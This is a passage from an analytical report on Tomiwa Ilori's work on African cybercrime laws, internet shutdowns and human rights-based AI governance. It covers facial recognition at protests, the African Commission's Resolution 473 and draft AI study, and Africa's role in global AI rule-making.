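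Elsewhere the law has become harsher. Niger amended its cybercrime law in 2024 to bring back prison sentences for content that disturbs public order, with terms of up to five years. In November 2025 its authorities arrested six journalists who had shared an invitation to a press conference. Mali arrested two journalists in June 2026 for criticising the military government's record on press freedom. One of them had earlier spoken out against misuse of the cybercrime law. Tanzania's restrictive laws remain largely intact.

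Global Partners Digital (2023) reviewed 80 cases in which sub-Saharan governments enforced laws against disinformation. Officials often targeted political critics, and often relied on outdated laws or applied the wrong ones. The use of outdated laws supports Ilori's case for repeal, but officials willing to apply the wrong law can probably find another after parliament repeals the first.

### "Life Interrupted" and the harm from shutdowns

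Governments can also block speech without prosecuting anyone. In *In Nigeria, the government weaponises the law against online expression* (Global Voices, 2021), Ilori criticised Nigeria for blocking whole websites under its communications act without first trying to restrict specific content. An internet shutdown goes further by cutting off or slowing the network, or blocking major platforms, for everyone in an area.

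Ilori's main study of shutdowns is "Life Interrupted", a report for the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, civil society and academics. The initiative commissioned it in 2020, and Ilori combined desk research with interviews in affected countries, according to Paradigm Initiative's *Understanding the Social Impacts of Network Disruptions*. Ilori asked practitioners and experts from civil society, universities, governments and international organisations how often shutdowns happened in their countries, how long they lasted, how widespread they were and how much they slowed connections.

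Interviewees from eleven countries reported more than 1,144 days of disruption between 2011 and 2020, according to Global Network Initiative's *New Report! Life Interrupted* (2021). The countries were Benin, Burundi, Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Egypt, Eritrea, Ethiopia, The Gambia, Kenya, Uganda and Zimbabwe. The total is best read as a rough figure because it doesn't come from technical measurements.

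The study's main contribution is to examine effects on daily life as well as on free expression. People lost public health information during the pandemic, news of election results, access to digital finance, and chances to work and study. The harm also reached people who had never been online. In the Promise Institute's *Life Interrupted*, a talk on the findings, Ilori stressed the damage to health care and education in regions that already had too little of both. Expert interviews are good for finding kinds of harm that campaigners have missed, but they can't show how many people suffered each one.

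In an earlier article, which TechCentral republished in July 2020, Ilori and Magnus Killander argue that shutdowns violate the right to development as well as civil and political rights. They cite Cameroon, which disrupted the internet in its anglophone region for more than 230 days in 2017 and 2018. They also cite a three-week shutdown in Somalia in 2017, when patients couldn't get treatment because they couldn't complete online medical paperwork.

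"Life Interrupted" recommends that advocates describe these everyday effects, work with companies and other groups, adapt their campaigns to local conditions, and use the African human rights bodies. This is sensible, since a health ministry or a bank may care about lost appointments or payments even if it doesn't care about censorship. It will do less to persuade a government that has already decided that an election justifies the disruption.

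### Can a shutdown ever be justified?

Ilori told Greene that internet shutdowns are not justified. Governments say they need them to stop hate speech, misinformation or exam cheating, but he considers it disproportionate to cut off everyone because some people are spreading hate. He thinks a government should instead prove that particular content is harmful and ask for only that content to be removed.

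An absolute rule against shutdowns goes slightly beyond the three-part test, which judges apply case by case. Still, a total shutdown will nearly always fail the test as long as a milder measure is available. Removing specific posts is one such measure, but it requires platforms to have moderators who can read them. If Ayalew is right about the shortage of moderators who work in African languages, a government facing real incitement may not get posts removed in time. That shortage is a much better reason to make platforms hire moderators than to impose a shutdown that also cuts off hospitals.

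Researchers also disagree about which governments shut down the internet. Ilori and Killander cite a 2019 paper that classed 17 of the 22 African countries with shutdowns as authoritarian and the other five as hybrid regimes. Gagliardone and Stremlau (2022) write that democratic governments have increasingly used shutdowns too, over fears of election disinformation and violence. Concern about violence may be sincere in some cases, but it is hard to believe in others, such as when Angola cut access for at least three hours in July 2025 before planned protests over fuel prices.

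### Shutdowns in 2025 and 2026

Governments shut down the internet 30 times in 15 African countries in 2025, according to Access Now's *Resilience and resistance* (2026). Protests and political instability accounted for 14 of these and elections for eight. Tanzania had the most shutdowns, with eight, including a five-day shutdown around its October election while government forces cracked down on protesters. Uganda, which has blocked Facebook for years, cut internet access again during its January 2026 election.

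The count leaves out Sudan, Algeria and Libya. With those three included, the country figures in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) add up to 36 shutdowns in 18 African countries. The total of 36 is one higher than expected, probably because a Cameroonian shutdown that also cut off the Central African Republic is counted under both countries. ADF Magazine's *Internet Shutdowns Spread in Africa* (2026) mixes the two counts and reports 36 shutdowns in 15 countries.

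Internet shutdowns in Africa are increasing, though the size of the increase is uncertain. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns at Record High in Africa as Access ‘Weaponised’* (2025) reports that Access Now first counted 21 African shutdowns in 2024, a record at the time. Context's *Africa's internet shutdowns double in less than a decade* reports that a later book gives 28 for the same year, up from 14 in 2016. Shutdowns can be hard to identify. Ilori told Greene that he lost his connection during the Nairobi protests of June 2024, and that his internet provider blamed a damaged undersea cable.

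Courts have ruled against several governments over internet shutdowns. Zimbabwe's High Court held in 2019 that the government had exceeded its powers, and the ECOWAS Court has since ruled against Togo, Guinea and Senegal. In July 2026 Mozambique's Constitutional Council struck down 18 provisions of a decree that gave the telecoms regulator broad control over traffic, according to CIPESA's *Mozambique’s Internet Shutdown Case* (2026). The Council held that a government needs lawful authority before it can try to justify a shutdown. A government that loses on this ground can ask parliament for the missing power. A ruling that the shutdown was disproportionate is harder to overcome with a new law, so Ilori's argument about proportionality would still matter after parliament granted that power.

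Protections against internet shutdowns are poorly enforced. The African Commission condemned shutdowns in a 2024 resolution, but the Institute for Security Studies reports that telecoms companies still carry them out, often because governments threaten their licences. Ilori and Killander had hoped that internet providers and civil society could resist shutdowns together, but a company that may lose its licence is unlikely to refuse an order unless a court has already ruled it illegal.

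## Human rights in AI governance and Africa's part in making the rules

Ilori appears to have written far less about artificial intelligence (AI) than about speech, privacy or shutdowns. His staff page at Human Rights Watch lists no articles, and his old page at the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights lists two media pieces, neither about AI. He may well have written or spoken about AI elsewhere, but he has no well-known assessment of Resolution 473, the African Commission's 2021 text on AI, or of Africa's place in global AI talks. His work on surveillance and on European platform law gives some idea of what he might say, but applying it to AI is an inference.

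### What a human rights-based approach means

A human rights-based approach sets rules for a technology based on people's rights and the duties states and companies owe them, and provides remedies for breaches. It starts with the person an AI system affects, such as a woman whose loan application was rejected by a bank's software. If the software penalised her for being a woman, she has a claim, and a court or regulator should be able to provide a remedy.

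Under voluntary ethics, by contrast, a company or government adopts principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability, and decides for itself what they require. Pollicy (2025), a Ugandan civic technology group, argues that international frameworks on AI, including those of UNESCO, the OECD and the African Union, rely mainly on such high-level principles. Many of these frameworks also predate the AI boom. Pollicy includes the European Union in this group, which is hard to reconcile with the EU's AI Act, a binding law with fines.

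The AI Act is the best-known example of risk-based regulation. It sorts uses of AI by how dangerous legislators think they are, bans a few, imposes heavy duties on those it classes as high-risk, and leaves most others lightly regulated. The Act is meant to protect fundamental rights, so the risk-based and rights-based approaches overlap. But a company can complete every assessment the law requires for a high-risk system and still violate somebody's rights with it.

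### Facial recognition at a protest

To see the difference, suppose police film a peaceful protest and use facial recognition software to compare every face in the crowd with a list of wanted people.

| | Voluntary ethics | Risk-based regulation | Human rights-based approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | The public in general | People exposed to a use the law lists as risky | Everyone whose face the police scan |
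| Who has to act? | Whoever adopted the principles | Developers and users of the system | The state, with a separate responsibility on the vendor |
| What is the test? | Whether the use seems fair and transparent | Whether the law bans the use, or sets conditions that the police have met | Whether the use is set by law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate |
| What follows from a breach? | Criticism | Fines or orders from a regulator | A court order, deletion of the data, compensation or a change in the law |

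The AI Act's rules depend heavily on how it categorises a use. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and they normally need approval in advance. If they record a crowd and run the footage through the software the next day, the Act classes the use as high-risk but does not ban it. The effect on a protester may be much the same, and under the three-part test the police would have to justify both uses.

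The European Court of Human Rights applied this kind of test in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist holding a banner. Police found pictures of him online, identified him and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A court fined him for not giving notice of his demonstration. Russia didn't expressly deny using facial recognition. The European court doubted that Russian law set clear enough limits on the technology, but it ruled against Russia mainly because it saw no pressing need to use such an intrusive method against a peaceful protester over a minor offence. It found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression, and awarded him damages. He had little prospect of collecting them because Russia had left the Council of Europe the year before.

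An African claimant would have to build the case from several texts. Article 11 of the African Charter protects assembly and article 9 protects expression. For privacy, the claimant could rely on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights through article 60 of the Charter, as Ilori did in *Framing a human rights approach to communication surveillance laws* (2021).

His safeguards for surveillance are also useful here, but Principle 41 of the 2019 Declaration, on which he relies, deals with people's communications, so a court would have to extend it by analogy to cover faces in a crowd. The requirement that surveillance be targeted would then be the hardest for the police to meet, because the software has to scan everyone in the crowd to find the few people on the list. A short list narrows the search but doesn't reduce the number of people scanned.

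Ugandan police said they used street cameras with facial recognition to find suspects after the opposition protests of November 2020. Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks* describes 2026 research, edited by Tony Roberts and Wairagala Wakabi, on systems that recognise faces or number plates in public places in eleven countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, Uganda and Zimbabwe. All eleven countries built their systems using Chinese technology. The researchers warn of digital authoritarianism if governments don't add safeguards soon. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026), which also covers countries outside Africa, such as Brazil, treats the use of facial recognition at protests as a distinct problem.

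In *Rethinking policy interventions on communications surveillance in Africa*, Ilori criticizes African governments for continuing to invest in intrusive equipment that helps close the space for civic activity. He proposes laws that respect human rights and take their direction from within Africa. Such a law would help a protester only if she found out that the police had identified her by camera, and she usually won't unless the police have to tell her. She would also need a court or data protection authority willing to rule against the police, and many of the authorities Ilori surveyed depended on the executive.

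### What companies owe

The human rights-based approach is weaker against the company that sold the cameras. Its main text for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011). Under these principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. The companies' responsibility is not a legal duty. A vendor that ignores it may lose customers or face criticism, roughly the same consequences as for ignoring its own ethics code.

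B-Tech, the parent of the UN project that Ilori advised, now has a toolkit for considering human rights at every stage of an AI system's life. According to Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026), the toolkit is meant to address the problem that human rights usually enter the discussion only after a system is in use, people have been harmed and courts are involved. The toolkit could prevent some of this harm, but companies don't have to use it. Abe and Eurallyah, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence through a Human Rights-Based Approach in Africa*, also treat AI as a problem of business and human rights, and worry that new technology could keep business and human rights principles from being realised.

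According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Pretoria Consultations*, several contributors to a July 2025 consultation in Pretoria on a possible international AI bill of human rights suggested a firmer basis for holding technology companies accountable. They thought articles 27 and 28 of the African Charter could help, since those articles set out duties as well as rights. But both articles place the duties on "every individual", a term that does not easily cover a foreign company.

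The state's duty to protect is probably a better route. In *SERAC v. Nigeria* (2001), a case about oil pollution in Ogoniland, the African Commission held Nigeria responsible for failing to protect people from damage by oil companies. By the same reasoning, a state that lets a private company run an abusive AI system could violate the Charter even if no official uses the system. The company itself would still escape accountability unless the state regulated it.

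### Resolution 473 and the draft study

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted Resolution 473, the *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021), at an online session in February 2021. In the preamble, the Commission recognised that AI and robotics present both "opportunities and perils" for human rights. The resolution covers AI and robotics in general, whereas the 2019 Declaration dealt with AI mainly on online platforms.

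The Commission called on states to:

- make the development and use of AI compatible with the rights and duties in the African Charter;
- be open about how AI is used, and make sure that the people affected can understand its decisions;
- adapt imported technology to African needs, and take African values seriously when writing rules;
- work towards a comprehensive legal and ethical framework for AI;
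- keep AI systems with far-reaching consequences under meaningful human control.

The Commission promised to carry out a study with a group of African experts and use it to develop guidelines and norms.

The resolution mixes the two approaches described above. Compatibility with the Charter is a legal standard, and a state that fails to meet it is already in breach of a treaty. The resolution also names fairness, inclusion and safety as guiding principles, which are closer to the language of ethics codes. Human control is the most demanding item on the list and could be the most useful to a claimant, but it needs a definition. For example, a police officer who approves every match the software suggests is formally in control of it, but that control probably doesn't protect the person arrested.

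The Centre for Human Rights (2021) at Pretoria welcomed the resolution a month later, noting that the private sector was mainly responsible for adopting these technologies in Africa. Ilori worked at the Centre at the time, but the statement is the Centre's and quotes its director, Frans Viljoen, so it isn't evidence of what Ilori thought.

The study took four years. Commissioners Solomon Ayele Dersso and Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo led it, according to the Centre for Human Rights' *Have your say*. The Commission posted a draft with provisional conclusions on 8 April 2025, under the title *Study on human and peoples’ rights and artificial intelligence* (African Commission on Human and Peoples’ Rights, 2025). Outsiders had a month to comment, until 8 May, according to KICTANet's *Call for Input on the Draft Study on Human and Peoples’ Rights* (2025).

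The African Commission study's boldest recommendation is a new African framework convention on AI, a treaty that would bind the states that ratified it. The rest of its advice is more familiar. MISA's *African Commission study on AI and emerging technologies in Africa* (2025), a summary by a southern African press freedom group, emphasises rules that protect data privacy and ensure ethical use, along with giving AI priority in national plans for economic growth.

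Groups that share the draft study's aims criticized it. In *Comments and Input*, the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) and members of the Digital Rights Alliance Africa argued that the study did not support its own recommendations. This matters especially for the proposed convention, because governments that don't want a new treaty will ask what is missing from the African Charter, and the study needs to include a convincing answer.

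A treaty could also take too long. The Malabo Convention needed nine years to collect fifteen ratifications, and AI systems will change a great deal in that time. If soft law should come first, as Ilori argued in his thesis about online harms, the Commission would do better to issue the guidelines it promised in 2021 and use experience with them to draft the treaty. It could also correct mistakes in guidelines without reopening negotiations. Meanwhile, the Commission has kept working on narrower questions, including a public consultation on AI and freedom of expression in July 2025. MISA (2025) used the occasion to call for AI legislation, inclusive design, and a requirement that media organisations label content that AI has generated or significantly altered.

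### Copying European rules

Ilori addresses global rule-making most clearly in *Contextualisation over Replication* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), which discusses how the EU's Digital Services Act, a law regulating online platforms, might affect African countries. He writes that the EU is notorious for using such laws to "dominate and pre-empt global digital standards". He wants African countries to develop their own rules on online content based on their own circumstances, and to borrow from the EU only where this would improve those rules.

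The exclusion he has in mind is indirect, since the EU does not force Kenya or Ghana to copy its laws. The EU legislates first, companies adjust their products to its market, and governments elsewhere find it easier to copy a finished statute than to write their own. An African country may then adopt duties that assume a well-funded regulator and independent courts.

Yilma and Mutung'u make the same argument about AI in *AI regulation in Africa*. More than a dozen African countries and the African Union have adopted AI strategies, often based on the European approach, but Yilma and Mutung'u want regulation grounded in African realities. Ilori would presumably agree, although his advice leaves room for selective borrowing. For example, the AI Act's limits on live facial recognition might improve the law in a country that has cameras but no rules for them. The Act's requirement of advance approval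 would do little good there, however, if the government chose who gave the approval.

### African participation in global AI talks

African states have been absent from some of the bodies and negotiations that produced international AI rules. The OECD, which issued influential AI principles in 2019, has no African members. The Council of Europe's 46 member states, the EU and eleven other countries, none of them African, drafted the Council's treaty on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. African states may be able to join the treaty, but only on terms that others have set.

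African states have formal equality at the UN. They hold 54 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, which in August 2025 set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. African governments also supported UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Their difficulty at the UN is having enough experts, money and agreement to use their seat well. More invitations to meetings would not solve the problems that African participants described in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). They called inclusion "not optional but existential" and said the continent could be sidelined because it has limited computing power, talent is concentrated elsewhere and African languages are poorly represented.

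The African Union has tried to improve coordination. In its digital compact, it urges countries to agree on common positions on AI governance and to take an effective part in negotiating the UN's Global Digital Compact, which led to the panel and the Dialogue. The African Union adopted its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Kimumwe, writing for CIPESA, says the strategy bases AI governance on ethical principles, democratic values, human rights and the rule of law. The strategy also covers investment, skills and cooperation between countries.

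The strategy is evidence that Africa has its own position on AI governance. It is less useful to people harmed by AI systems, because it is not a treaty and creates no new right to complain. African governments can also endorse it without acting on it, and the national regulators that would have to apply it often lack enough staff and independence.

African organisations have used the UN process to make specific proposals. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* asked the Dialogue to collect good practices and flexible policy frameworks rather than set detailed, prescriptive rules, so that African countries could adapt them to their own circumstances. It also asked for firm red lines, ideally in a global convention on AI and "human and peoples' rights", a phrase from the African Charter. The combination makes sense if the red lines are few. Flexible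 rules alone would leave people with little more than ethics principles, and Access Now wants global frameworks that are binding and enforceable. But the Center admits that a convention would be hard to achieve in the current political climate, and participants at the Pretoria consultation were divided over a binding instrument.

In July 2026, Research ICT Africa took part in a Geneva event on AI and human rights that the UN human rights office held with the Global Network Initiative and others. A place on a panel lets an African research group present its views but does not give it a vote on the text of the rules.

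The same gap exists in military AI. In its 2025 submission to the UN on the subject, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights stressed that global frameworks need African perspectives. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) still recommended that the African Union take part in the UN's discussions on lethal weapons. It also recommended national bodies to oversee AI and more cooperation among countries of the global South, which would help African governments bring evidence and allies to such talks.

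### Does international law carry colonial hierarchies?

Okoth and Effoduh argue in TWAILR's *TWAILing AI Governance* that better representation may not be enough if the legal system itself favours powerful states. They write in the tradition of Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), whose scholars study how international law has served colonial and former colonial powers. On their account, legal frameworks for AI appear neutral but preserve existing hierarchies. A few powers draft the main instruments with little or no input from the global South, and African states lack the leverage to do anything but adopt them.

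Their two main examples, the OECD principles and the AI Act, support only part of this. The AI Act is EU legislation, so African governments would not be expected to help write it, and the complaint is about its influence abroad. Neither text is a human rights treaty, so even if both are as one-sided as Okoth and Effoduh believe, that would not discredit the African Charter.

Ilori doesn't address their essay, but his work supports a reply to it. He locates the colonial inheritance mostly in domestic speech laws and treats international law as a tool for removing it. Some of the standards he uses are also African, drawn from the Charter and the 2019 Declaration.

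This reply works well for sedition laws, where a Nigerian journalist can use the Charter against a colonial offence, but less well for AI. African institutions have had decades to shape the standards on expression, while governments are still writing the rules on AI, so who drafts them matters more. The imbalance that Okoth and Effoduh describe is also partly economic. The Charter recognises a right to development, which Ilori and Killander used in their case against shutdowns, and lawyers could use it to argue that Africans should share in the benefits of AI. But the Charter binds African states, and the companies that control the most capable models and most of the computing power are in the United States and China.
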